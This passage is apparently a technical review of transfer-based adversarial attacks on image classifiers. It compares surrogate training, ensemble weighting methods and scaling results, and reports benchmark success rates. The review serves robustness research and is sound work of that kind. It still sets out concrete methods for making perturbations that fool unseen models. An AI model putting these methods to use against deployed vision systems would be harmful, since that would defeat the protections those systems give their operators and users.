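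The attack still had a maximum-norm limit of 16 and ran for 300 iterations. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each victim model assigned to the target. CLIP, a model trained to match images with short descriptions, labels a photograph by finding the class name that fits best.

| Surrogate's training limit | Loss | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
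| None | Logit | 40.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 59.4 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | Logit | 78.8 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 69.3 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| 1 | Logit | 62.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

A small amount of adversarial training on the surrogate nearly doubled the logit attack's success on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. At a training limit of 1, cross-entropy overtook the logit loss on VGG-16, so the logit loss's advantage depends partly on the surrogate.

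Too much adversarial training made the surrogate worse again. Attacks on convolutional victims worked best with a limit of about 0.1, while attacks on ViT and CLIP worked best with a limit between 0.5 and 1. Springer and colleagues think that a slightly robust network relies on features that every ordinary network also uses, while a very robust one ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary victims depend on.

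To test this, they altered photographs until the surrogate's last internal layer responded to each one as it did to a different, chosen photograph. They then compared the victim's internal responses to the two pictures. With an ordinary surrogate, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 on VGG-16 and 0.07 on ViT. With a training limit of 0.1 it rose to 0.53 and 0.20, and with a limit of 5 it fell back to 0.33 and 0.09. The attack's success rose and fell in roughly the same way, as expected if shared features are responsible. All the surrogates were ResNet-50s, so the best training limits may differ for other designs.

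### Smoothness and similarity

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall by two properties of the surrogate, smoothness and similarity. A smooth surrogate's gradient changes slowly as the image changes. Similarity is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's.

Adversarial training makes a network smoother because it penalises the worst rise in the loss near each training image. Where the loss is at a local minimum, its slope is zero, and the worst rise within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ is approximately

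$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss at that point. Training that keeps the rise small must therefore keep the curvature small.

Zhang and colleagues found that as the training limit rose, the surrogate's curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while its similarity to ordinary victims declined steadily. A small limit therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of similarity, but raising the limit further keeps reducing similarity and adds almost no smoothness. They suspect that similarity falls because the surrogate is learning from images unlike those the victim learned from.

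If so, other ways of altering the training data should also make worse surrogates. They tested this on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ResNet-50 surrogates and a limit of 16. The figures are percentages of images that VGG-16 assigned to the target.

| Surrogate's training | Target reached |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.6 |
| Adversarial | 84.7 |
| Penalty on the size of the loss's pixel gradient | 84.5 |
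| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 76.0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation with a penalty on the logits' pixel gradients | 88.7 |
| Mixup, mild setting (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 15.7 |
| CutMix, mild setting (pastes part of one image into another) | 6.5 |
| Label smoothing, mild setting (gives every wrong class a little probability) | 4.0 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights where nearby weights also give a low loss. The differences among the best surrogates are uncertain, because results varied by up to 14 percentage points between training runs, but the gap between the smoother surrogates and the three with altered data is far larger than this variation.

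Label smoothing made the networks smoother but ruined them as surrogates, so smoothness alone is not enough. Sharpness-aware minimisation gave less smooth networks than the gradient penalties did but usually better surrogates on CIFAR-10, although the gradient penalties gave better surrogates on ImageNette. These results qualify the earlier finding by Demontis and colleagues that simpler, more heavily regularised surrogates do better. They also leave attackers with a practical problem, because an attacker can measure a surrogate's smoothness but not its similarity to an unknown victim.

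### Single surrogates in the 2026 benchmark

In their targeted tests, Wang and colleagues ran each iterative method for 300 iterations on one ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 16. The table shows four of the results as percentages.

| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1 | 54.2 | 21.6 |
| Everywhere Attack | 99.8 | 64.2 | 23.0 |
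| Learned transformations (L2T) | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 |

Clean feature mixup randomly blends the surrogate's internal features for the image with those for unaltered photographs. The Everywhere Attack works on many small regions of the image at once, so that whichever regions the victim model attends to contain features of the target. L2T searches for the best combination of input transformations at each iteration. Although it was designed for untargeted attacks, on ViT it beat every method in the benchmark that was designed for targeted ones.

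The logit attack's 22.8 per cent on VGG-16 is much lower than the 62.7 per cent that Zhao and colleagues reported, or the 40.0 per cent that Springer and colleagues got from an ordinary ResNet-50. In the benchmark, the attack often failed to fool even the surrogate, which left little to transfer. This may be partly because of the surrogate's weights. Wang and colleagues recommend a newer public version of ResNet-50 that was trained with stronger data augmentation, and the ImageNette results suggest that some kinds of augmentation make a network a much worse surrogate. The benchmark's figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating the most that a single surrogate can achieve.

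Studies agree more closely on the low rate on ViT. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports 2.7 per cent for the logit loss from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, and Springer and colleagues reported 3.9. But the method *Everywhere Attack* introduced raised the rate only to 9.2 per cent in that paper, compared with 23.0 in the benchmark, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way. In 2021, Springer and colleagues reached 33.4 per cent on ViT just by changing the surrogate, a higher rate than all but one of the benchmark's iterative single-surrogate results.

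Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can need very different amounts of computation. Over 300 iterations, a method that averages the gradients of 20 altered copies of an image needs 6,000 gradient computations, while the plain logit attack needs 300. Wang and colleagues note that many recent methods succeed partly because of this extra computation, and they urge researchers to report it. Generators have to be trained first, but can then alter each new photograph in a single pass. M3D, the best generator in the benchmark, made VGG-16 choose the target class for 89.2 per cent of images and ViT for 32.5 per cent.

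This comparison excludes some newer targeted attacks because they have no perturbation limit. For example, *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to add a second object to the scene.

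## 2020 to 2026: weighting the models and reconciling their gradients

Attackers usually give several surrogates equal weight, and the surrogates' gradients can then cancel one another. Suppose four surrogates in an untargeted attack have gradient entries of 5, −2, −2 and −0.9 for the same pixel value. The average is 0.025, so the sign step moves the value up by the full amount, although three of the four entries are negative. Researchers have tried to reduce this conflict by correcting the gradients, changing the weights, or updating the image with one surrogate at a time. The original papers report higher success than equal averaging, but a 2026 benchmark that ran the methods under the same settings found almost no improvement from most of them.

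### Correcting each surrogate's gradient

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, adapted a technique that reduces noise when a network trains on a few examples at a time. Their attack, SVRE, treats the surrogates as the training examples. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The attacker computes the average gradient $\bar g(x_n)$ of all the surrogates at the current image.
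2. The attacker copies the image and updates the copy many times. Each update picks one surrogate $i$ at random and uses the corrected gradient
$$\tilde g = \nabla L_i(\tilde x) - \big(\nabla L_i(x_n) - \bar g(x_n)\big)$$
where $\tilde x$ is the copy.
3. The attacker discards the copy and uses the accumulated corrected gradients to update the real image once.

The bracket is the amount by which surrogate $i$'s gradient differed from the average at the start of the iteration. For example, suppose two surrogates' gradients have entries of 5 and −3 for a pixel value, with an average of 1, and that on the copy these entries become 4.5 and −2.5. Without the correction, the value would move up or down depending on which surrogate the attacker picked. The corrected entries are 0.5 and 1.5, so it moves up either way. Their average is still 1, so the correction reduces the disagreement without changing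 the average direction.

Xiong and colleagues used three of four Inception and ResNet networks as surrogates and the fourth as the victim, with a perturbation limit of 16 and ten iterations. When both attacks used momentum, SVRE had an average untargeted success rate of 93.6 per cent, compared with 84.1 per cent for averaging the logits. SVRE also needed nine times as many gradient computations. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because averaging the logits transferred worse when it ran for enough iterations to use the same number.

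However, random resizing and slight smoothing of the gradient achieved a similar gain, bringing the equal average to 93.3 per cent with no extra gradient computations. Adding SVRE to these raised it to 96.1 per cent.

### Weights from trial steps

SVRE leaves the weights equal. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, recalculated them at every iteration. Their attack, AdaEA, takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient and measures every surrogate's loss on the result. If $s_{j,i}$ is surrogate $j$'s loss after a step along surrogate $i$'s gradient, the weight of surrogate $i$ is

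$$w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\beta}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{s_{j,i}}{s_{j,j}}$$

Each ratio compares surrogate $i$'s step with surrogate $j$'s own step, so a surrogate gets more weight if its steps also work on the others. The constant $\beta$, which the team set to 10, exaggerates the differences. If three surrogates have average ratios of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

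AdaEA also filters out gradients at pixels where the surrogates conflict. At each pixel, a surrogate's gradient has three entries, one per colour. The filter takes the cosine between these vectors for every pair of surrogates and averages the results. If the average is −0.3 or lower, it sets the gradient at that pixel to zero. With four surrogates, the average can't be lower than −1/3, which is its value when two gradients point one way and two point the opposite way. A split of three against one gives an average of 0, so the filter keeps the gradient. The filter therefore mostly removes gradients at pixels where the surrogates are evenly divided.

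The surrogates were two convolutional networks and two small vision transformers, and the victims were four larger networks of each kind. With a limit of 8 and no momentum, these were the average untargeted success rates, in per cent:

| Dataset | Equal average | SVRE | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet | 46.4 | 46.4 | 49.4 |

Most of the ImageNet gain came from attacks on transformers, where the average success rate rose from 38.7 to 43.7 per cent. The average for attacks on convolutional networks rose by only one percentage point.

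AdaEA also seems to need a mixed ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with two convolutional and two transformer surrogates, it raised success on transformers from 24.4 to 51.0 per cent. With only three convolutional surrogates, it raised success just from 10.8 to 13.6 per cent. Increasing $\beta$ raised success against transformers but lowered it against convolutional networks, so the weights may have worked mainly by favouring the transformer surrogates.

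### Flat regions near shared optima

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, started from the shape of the loss. Let $L_i$ be the loss that the attack minimises on network $i$, and let $p_i$ be the nearest image at which that loss reaches a minimum. Close to $p_i$,

$$L_i(x) \approx L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

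where the matrix $H_i$ describes the curvature. The loss stays low if $x$ is close to $p_i$ or if the curvature is small. The team therefore looked for images that lie in a flat region and are close to a minimum for every surrogate. They named such an image a common weakness, and their attack the Common Weakness Attack, or CWA.

Each iteration begins with a small step in the wrong direction, which raises the attack's loss. Starting from there makes the attack favour regions where a small disturbance does little harm. The attacker then goes through the surrogates one by one:

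$$x^{(i)} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{(i-1)} - \beta\, m_i\big), \qquad m_i = \mu\, m_{i-1} + \frac{\nabla L_i(x^{(i-1)})}{\|\nabla L_i(x^{(i-1)})\|_2}$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the image after the wrong step, and $\beta$ is a step size unrelated to AdaEA's constant. After the last surrogate, the total movement $x^{(k)} - x_n$ is added to an ordinary momentum sum, whose sign determines the real update.

Using the surrogates in turn is meant to make their gradients point in more similar directions. Each gradient after the first depends partly on how the earlier steps changed the image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that, on average, this dependence moves the image toward places where the surrogates' gradients are more closely aligned.

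Their proof assumes that $\beta$ is vanishingly small, but the experiments used 50, so the proof doesn't cover the attack as the team ran it. With pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale, a step of Euclidean length 50 changes a 224 by 224 image by a root mean square of about 33 out of 255. This is twice the perturbation limit, so clipping must have reduced many of the changes.

The main experiment used four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks (a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, XCiT-S12). The perturbation limit was 16, and the attacks ran for ten iterations. Against leading defended models, CWA with momentum beat averaged logits with momentum by about 30 percentage points. Even without the momentum sum, CWA fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 59.2 per cent for averaged logits with momentum.

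The largest gains came when one of the surrogates resembled the victim. Against a larger adversarially trained XCiT, the attack's success rate rose from 22.8 to 77.7 per cent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues think the other surrogates outweigh the one that resembles the victim when all are averaged equally.

Without the two adversarially trained surrogates, CWA lost its advantage on transformers. These are the untargeted success rates, in per cent, when only the four ResNets served as surrogates and every attack used momentum:

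| Victim | Averaged logits | SVRE | CWA's wrong step only | Full CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 46.6 |
| Swin-S | 60.3 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| MaxViT-T | 61.6 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 54.5 |

Searching for flat regions still helped here, but going through the surrogates in turn made the attack worse. With a different set of Inception and ResNet surrogates, full CWA beat averaging the logits by only one to two points on the same victims.

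*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) averages the logits of two convolutional surrogates with equal weights while searching for flat regions. It reports higher success than earlier gradient-based attacks for all six pairs of surrogates tested.

### One batch or one model at a time

Before CWA, Che, Borji and colleagues (2019), in *A New Ensemble Adversarial Attack Powered by Long-term Gradient Memories*, had updated an image with different models in turn for a more practical reason. Graphics memory limited how many models they could attack at once, so they divided a larger collection into batches of four. The attack spends up to 20 iterations on a batch, then starts the next batch $b$ with

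$$x_0^{(b)} = x_{\text{end}}^{(b-1)}, \qquad m_0^{(b)} = \beta_1\, m_{\text{end}}^{(b-1)}$$

where $\beta_1$ determines how much momentum carries over. Earlier batches therefore keep influencing the direction of the update after the attacker has finished with them. The models in this study translated images or predicted where people would look, so its results say little about transfer between classifiers.

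SMER applies a similar idea to classifiers and adds learned weights. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that perturbs the image with each surrogate separately and adjusts the weights through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward.

### Several models from one trained network

All these methods need several separately trained networks. An attacker with only one network can make variants of it instead. Ghost Networks, an early method, makes them by randomly switching off some of the network's units and altering its skip connections.

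LGV (large geometric vicinity) continues training the network at a high learning rate, which keeps the weights from settling. The attacker saves the weights at several points and attacks the resulting models one after another in random order.

MBA (More Bayesian Attack) chooses the variants by probability. It fine-tunes the network once to estimate a distribution over its weights, in which weights that fit the training data well are more likely. It then draws $S$ sets of weights, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_S$, and looks for the image that maximises their average loss:

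$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L(x', y;\, \theta_s)$$

A perturbation that depends on the exact weights of one variant should have less effect on the average. But the variants all have the same architecture, so averaging doesn't discourage patterns specific to that architecture.

### Weights tuned with the victim's answers

AdaEA and SMER choose their weights without any information about the victim. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, let the victim's answers guide the choice. Their attack, BASES, minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses toward the target class:

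$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, L_i(x',t)$$

The attack first sends the victim model an image made with equal weights for all the surrogates. If that fails, it picks one surrogate and makes two new images, one with a higher weight for that surrogate and one with a lower weight. It sends both to the victim, keeps the weights that gave the lower loss, and moves on to another surrogate. The search is fast because it adjusts about 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values.

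The victim models were VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, all convolutional ImageNet classifiers. Targeted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with an average of three queries per image, at least 30 times fewer than earlier query-based attacks. Untargeted attacks succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time with one or two queries. The first attempt takes one query and each change of weights takes two more, so an average of three corresponds to one change.

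This suggests that equal weights are often not the best choice for a particular victim. But each new image starts from the previous perturbation, so some of the improvement may come from the extra iterations. The attack is also no longer a pure transfer attack, because it tunes the weights by querying the victim, which an attacker without query access can't do. In its standard form, it needs the victim's scores as well as its labels.

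### The equal average in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark compared all of these methods except BASES and the batch attack. The basic set of surrogates was four convolutional networks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Untargeted attacks ran for ten iterations with a limit of 16. The overall average covers 13 models: the four surrogates, four transformers and five defended classifiers. All figures are percentages.

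| Method | Overall average | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Average of the four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 66.8 | 32.2 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 54.4 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 32.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 31.5 | 49.7 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 54.2 |
| SMER | 65.3 | 33.0 | 51.8 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 55.3 |
| CWA | 59.7 | 23.9 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 49.9 | 39.7 |
| LGV | 58.8 | 28.0 | 35.8 | 58.8 | 55.9 | 44.6 |
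| MBA | 74.1 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 87.3 | 82.1 | 71.0 |

The overall average is a poor measure of transfer because it includes the surrogates. SMER fooled the surrogates slightly less often than the equal average did, so it scores 1.5 points lower overall, even though it scores 0.9 points higher on the transformers. AdaEA's overall lead of 0.3 points comes almost entirely from two of the defended classifiers.

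Wang and colleagues conclude that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform equal weighting, but their own figures don't support this. Three of the four have a lower overall average than equal weighting, and three do worse on the transformers. The leads of AdaEA and SMER are too small to count as clear improvements with 1,000 images.

Differences in the surrogates explain much of the gap between the original papers and the benchmark. AdaEA's gains came mostly from ensembles that mixed convolutional networks with transformers, and the benchmark's basic set has no transformers. CWA did best when one of its adversarially trained surrogates resembled the victim, and the basic set has no adversarially trained models. In the CWA paper's own test with four ResNets, CWA was 2 to 7 points worse than the equal average on transformers. In the benchmark it was 8 to 18 points worse, so something besides the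 choice of surrogates must also have hurt its performance.

The evidence on SVRE is harder to reconcile. Xiong and colleagues tested whether images transferred from some convolutional networks to another, which the benchmark can't test because all four of its undefended convolutional networks are surrogates. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that SVRE beat the equal average by 7 to 10 points on transformers, with convolutional surrogates and the benchmark's perturbation limit and number of iterations. In the AdaEA paper, SVRE made no difference on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 with momentum it cut average success from 37.1 to 23.0 per cent. SVRE's benefit therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up that none of these papers isolates.

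MBA was the only method in the table that clearly beat the equal average. The benchmark lists the same four surrogates for every method, but MBA's results look more like those of an attack on ResNet-50 alone. In the targeted test, ResNet-50 classified 97.1 per cent of MBA's images as the target class, while Inception-v3 did so for only 39.4 per cent. If MBA did use only ResNet-50, then variants of one fine-tuned network transferred better to transformers than four different networks with equal weights.

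MEF, another attack in the benchmark, searches for flat regions around the image using only ResNet-50. It fooled ViT 68.4 per cent of the time, PiT 80.8, Visformer 88.7 and Swin 88.3. It beat MBA on all four transformers, though only slightly on Visformer.

### Targeted attacks in the benchmark

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues kept the limit of 16 and ran 300 iterations. SASD-WS, a method designed for targeted attacks, retrains the surrogate to have a flatter loss and rescales its weights to imitate an ensemble of smaller networks. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified as the target class, as a range for the four surrogates in the basic set and individually for each transformer.

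| Method | Basic surrogates | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 40.4 to 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AdaEA | 0.5 to 78.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SVRE | 9.0 to 50.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| MBA | 39.4 to 97.1 | 14.8 | 27.1 | 68.5 | 52.3 |
| SASD-WS | 66.8 to 90.5 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 64.5 | 41.8 |

AdaEA and SVRE often failed to reach the target even on the surrogates, so their results are weak evidence about transfer. The original papers on both methods tested only untargeted attacks. AdaEA's weights also need changing for a targeted attack, because a successful step then lowers the loss. Without that change, the formula would give the most weight to the surrogate whose steps work worst on the others. The benchmark paper leaves each method's detailed settings to its code, so a failure to adapt the methods to targeted attacks is only a possible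 explanation.

Images made with an equally weighted average fooled three of the surrogates almost every time, but fooled VGG-16 only 40.4 per cent of the time. Averaging probabilities could produce this pattern, because a surrogate that is much further from being fooled than the others then has little influence. Averaging logits could also produce it if changing the pixels changes VGG-16's logits less than the other surrogates' logits.

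A fading cross-entropy gradient may have contributed to the poor transfer, but the lack of varied inputs probably mattered at least as much. By default, the benchmark's ensemble attacks use momentum without random resizing, and Zhao and colleagues had found that momentum alone produced hardly any targeted transfer. Their own successful ensemble attacks also used resizing.

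## 2024 to 2026: what adding more models does

The benchmark's basic ensemble had four surrogates, and few earlier attacks used more than ten. Since 2024, researchers have attacked as many as 64 classifiers at once and have tried to prove that larger ensembles transfer better. In the experiments, the success rate keeps rising as the ensemble grows, but each further gain requires many more models than the last. The proofs are consistent with these results but too loose to determine how many models an attacker should use.

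### The image as the thing being fitted

The theory builds on Dong and colleagues' analogy, in which the image corresponds to the model being trained, the surrogates to its training examples, and transfer to its performance on new data. On this view, an attack on four surrogates fits 150,528 pixel values to four examples. It is easy to fit so few examples almost perfectly, so success on the surrogates is weak evidence of transfer. By the same analogy, the usual remedies for overfitting should help, such as using more surrogates and more varied ones.

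### Transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into a theory of untargeted attacks. They suppose that the surrogates and the victim all come from one large population of models. For an altered image $x$ with correct label $y$, the average loss over the population and the average over $k$ surrogates are

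$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad L_E(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell(f_i(x),y)$$

The attacker would like the image in the norm ball with the highest $L_P$, which we can call $x^*$, but can only compute $L_E$ and has to settle for the image $x$ that maximises that. The transferability error is the resulting shortfall:

$$TE(x) = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x)$$

An error of zero means that no other permitted image would do more damage across the population. The attack can still fail, since even $x^*$ may fool few models if most are robust.

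For a squared loss, with labels of +1 and −1, the average loss splits into two parts. If $\bar f$ is the models' average output,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Suppose the true label is 1 and two models output −1 and −0.6. Their losses are 4 and 2.56, which average 3.28. The average output is −0.8, so the vulnerability is 1.8², or 3.24. Each output is 0.2 from the average, so the diversity is 0.2², or 0.04. The two parts add up to the average loss, 3.28.

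The same split holds for $L_P$, with averages over the whole population, so the transferability error falls when either part rises. Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. The equation alone doesn't justify the advice about diversity, because the attacker's choice of surrogates doesn't set the population's disagreement about an image. More disagreement can also mean fewer fooled models. If the two outputs were −2 and 0.4, the average output would still be −0.8 and the average loss would rise to 4.68, but the second model would classify the image correctly.

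They also prove a version for probabilities, in which the average prediction is the rescaled geometric mean. Averaging the logits gives exactly this mean, so in the notation used earlier for the different averages,

$$J_{\text{loss}} = J_{\text{logit}} + \text{diversity}$$

where the diversity is never negative. A targeted attacker who averages losses is trying to make this sum small, and so also pushes the surrogates toward agreement. An untargeted attacker is trying to make it large, which rewards disagreement and can leave one surrogate unfooled. This may help to explain why averaging losses did well in the targeted experiments of 2017 and badly in the untargeted ones.

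### A bound that shrinks as the ensemble grows

The main theorem in the paper is an upper limit on the transferability error. In one version, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of surrogates,

$$TE(x) \le 4R_k + 6\beta\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{H}}{\delta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest value the loss can take. $H$ measures how much the surrogates depend on one another, and equals 1 if they are independent.

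$R_k$ is a measure of complexity from learning theory. It is based on splitting the surrogates at random into two groups and looking for an image with a high loss on the first group and a low loss on the second. If such an image exists for nearly every split, $R_k$ is large, and an attacker can easily find images that work only on a particular set of surrogates. For simple layered networks, Yao and colleagues show that $R_k$ is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and that this bound is lower for networks with smaller weights.

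The bound therefore falls if the attacker uses more models, simpler models or less dependent ones, but halving it takes four times as many models. It is also very loose. With a loss that never exceeds 1, independent surrogates and a probability of 95 per cent, the second term alone is 3.1 for 18 surrogates and 1.6 for 64, and drops below 1 only at 171. A transferability error can't exceed 1 under such a loss, so the theorem doesn't limit the error for any smaller ensemble.

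Real classifiers are not independent either. They often share training images and tend to misclassify the same pictures. Yao and colleagues account for this dependence through $H$, but doing so can cancel the benefit of adding models. In a simplified example, they fix the parameters of some surrogates and let the rest vary. If the fixed surrogates are a constant share of the ensemble, the bound does not shrink to zero as the attacker adds models.

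The remaining assumptions are also hard to meet. Ordinary cross-entropy loss has no upper bound, and an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model can't check that it comes from the same population as the surrogates.

### Tests with 54 small networks

Yao and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST (small greyscale images of digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They built six designs, three fully connected and three convolutional, each with one to three layers before the classification layer. They trained each design with every combination of three image transformations and three weight penalty strengths, which gave 54 networks. The model under attack was a ResNet-18.

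A single attack used up to 18 of these networks, and success rose as the ensemble grew on all three datasets. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ensemble size. The ensembles started with fully connected networks and only later added convolutional ones, which were more like the convolutional victim.

Diversity, the disagreement among the models, contributed almost nothing to the sum. It was about a tenth of the size of the vulnerability, the average damage to the models, while an attack was running, and about a hundredth when the team added models on CIFAR-10. There, diversity sometimes fell while success kept rising, so the rise in success came with a rise in vulnerability. Varied surrogates could still help by making it harder for the attack to rely on a quirk of one design, but this split doesn't measure that.

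The results on complexity are more mixed than the bound suggests. When Yao and colleagues capped the size of the surrogates' weights, average accuracy after the attack was 92.1 per cent with the tightest cap, 77.9 per cent with a cap ten times looser and 80.5 per cent with the loosest. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so surrogates could be too simple or too complex. Springer and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall in attack strength with adversarial training.

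On ImageNet, the team retrained three surrogates with a loss that gave them slightly smaller weights. This raised the success rate of a plain momentum attack from 37.3 to 39.0 per cent on a vision transformer and from 66.0 to 68.9 per cent on ResNet-50.

### From one surrogate to 64

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Chuan Liu, Huanran Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of ensemble size on a much larger scale. They randomly drew ensembles of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 models from 64 public classifiers. The seven victim models had other designs, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The attack aimed 100 photographs at five target classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), with a perturbation limit of 8, half the usual benchmark value. It ran for 40 iterations and combined CWA with random changes to the image's frequencies.

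Plotted against the logarithm of the ensemble size $T$, the success rate rose in roughly a straight line:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one surrogate gives 10 per cent and each doubling adds 12 points, four surrogates give 34 per cent, 16 give 58 and 64 give 82. The last 32 models together add only as much as the second model did alone.

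In this example the line would pass 100 per cent at 256 surrogates, so the real curve has to flatten before then. Chuan Liu and colleagues accept that their law holds only while the success rate is well below 100 per cent. They report rates near 100 per cent against classifiers outside the ensemble.

With cars and ships as targets, the full attack succeeded 62 to 65 per cent of the time on Swin-v2 and 58 to 62 per cent on ConvNeXt. When momentum replaced the frequency changes, success fell to between 36 and 44 per cent on Swin-v2 and to 52 or 53 per cent on ConvNeXt. Varying the inputs therefore still mattered a lot in an ensemble attack. In the same comparison, success on ResNet-50 was 77 to 79 per cent, but that network is also listed as a surrogate, so those figures may not measure transfer.

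The data behind the law are fairly limited. With 100 photographs, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points, and results for small ensembles varied a lot with the choice of surrogates. The team fitted lines to four of the seven victims. Seven models are also limited evidence for their strong claim that the slope $\alpha$ depends only on the victim's architecture once the target is fixed.

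Larger ensembles also covered more designs. Judging by their names, 11 of the 64 surrogates are vision transformers or hybrids with convolutional networks. A single surrogate drawn at random has a 17 per cent chance of being one of these, while a random ensemble of 16 has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. Some of the gain on a transformer such as Swin may therefore come from a better chance of including a surrogate with a similar design to the victim's, rather than from the number of models. If so, an attacker could get part of the benefit from a few well-chosen surrogates.

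### Whether the loss falls exponentially

Chuan Liu and colleagues plot the victims' loss on a linear scale against the number of models in the ensemble on a logarithmic scale. The fitted lines are straight, so the loss falls with the logarithm of the number of models. This is much slower than an exponential decrease, although they write that the loss "decreases exponentially" as the ensemble grows.

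Suppose the loss is 6 with one surrogate and 5.5 with two. On a straight line of this kind, each doubling of the number of models lowers the loss by 0.5, so it is still 3 with 64. If the loss fell exponentially, each added model would cut it by a twelfth, and it would be about 0.02 with 64. Because each equal drop in the loss takes twice as many models, the number of models needed grows exponentially with the total drop.

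The paper's theorem predicts a third shape. If the attacker draws $T$ surrogates independently from one population, the gap between the image's average loss on that population and the lowest achievable loss shrinks like $1/T$. Going from one model to two would remove half the original gap, and going from two to four would remove another quarter of it. On the logarithmic plot, this curve would flatten quickly, whereas the fitted lines keep falling at the same rate.

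The theorem is also useful only for enormous ensembles. For the cross-entropy loss it gives an expected gap of $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image and $T$ is the number of surrogates. With 150,528 values and 64 surrogates, the gap is 1,176, although a classifier that gave all 1,000 classes equal probability would have a loss of only 6.9. The proof also sets the gradient at the best image to zero, which ignores the perturbation limit. Chuan Liu and colleagues point out that their models break the assumption of independence. Their models include eight RegNets, seven VGGs and five ResNets, most of them trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The researchers describe the theorem as a motivation for the experiments, and only the measurements support the law. The trend disappeared when the victim models were adversarially trained.

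### The cost of another model

Each surrogate model adds computation. An attack with 64 models and 40 iterations needs 2,560 gradients per photograph, and using frequency-altered copies of the photograph multiplies that total by the number of copies.

In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), adding a fourth surrogate to an ensemble of three raised a momentum attack's average success on eight victim models from 40.6 to 45.2 per cent. It also raised the running time from 4.5 to 5.4 minutes and memory use from 13.3 to 18.4 gigabytes. Going from three surrogates to four is about 0.4 of a doubling on a log scale, so the gain in success is equivalent to about 11 points per doubling.

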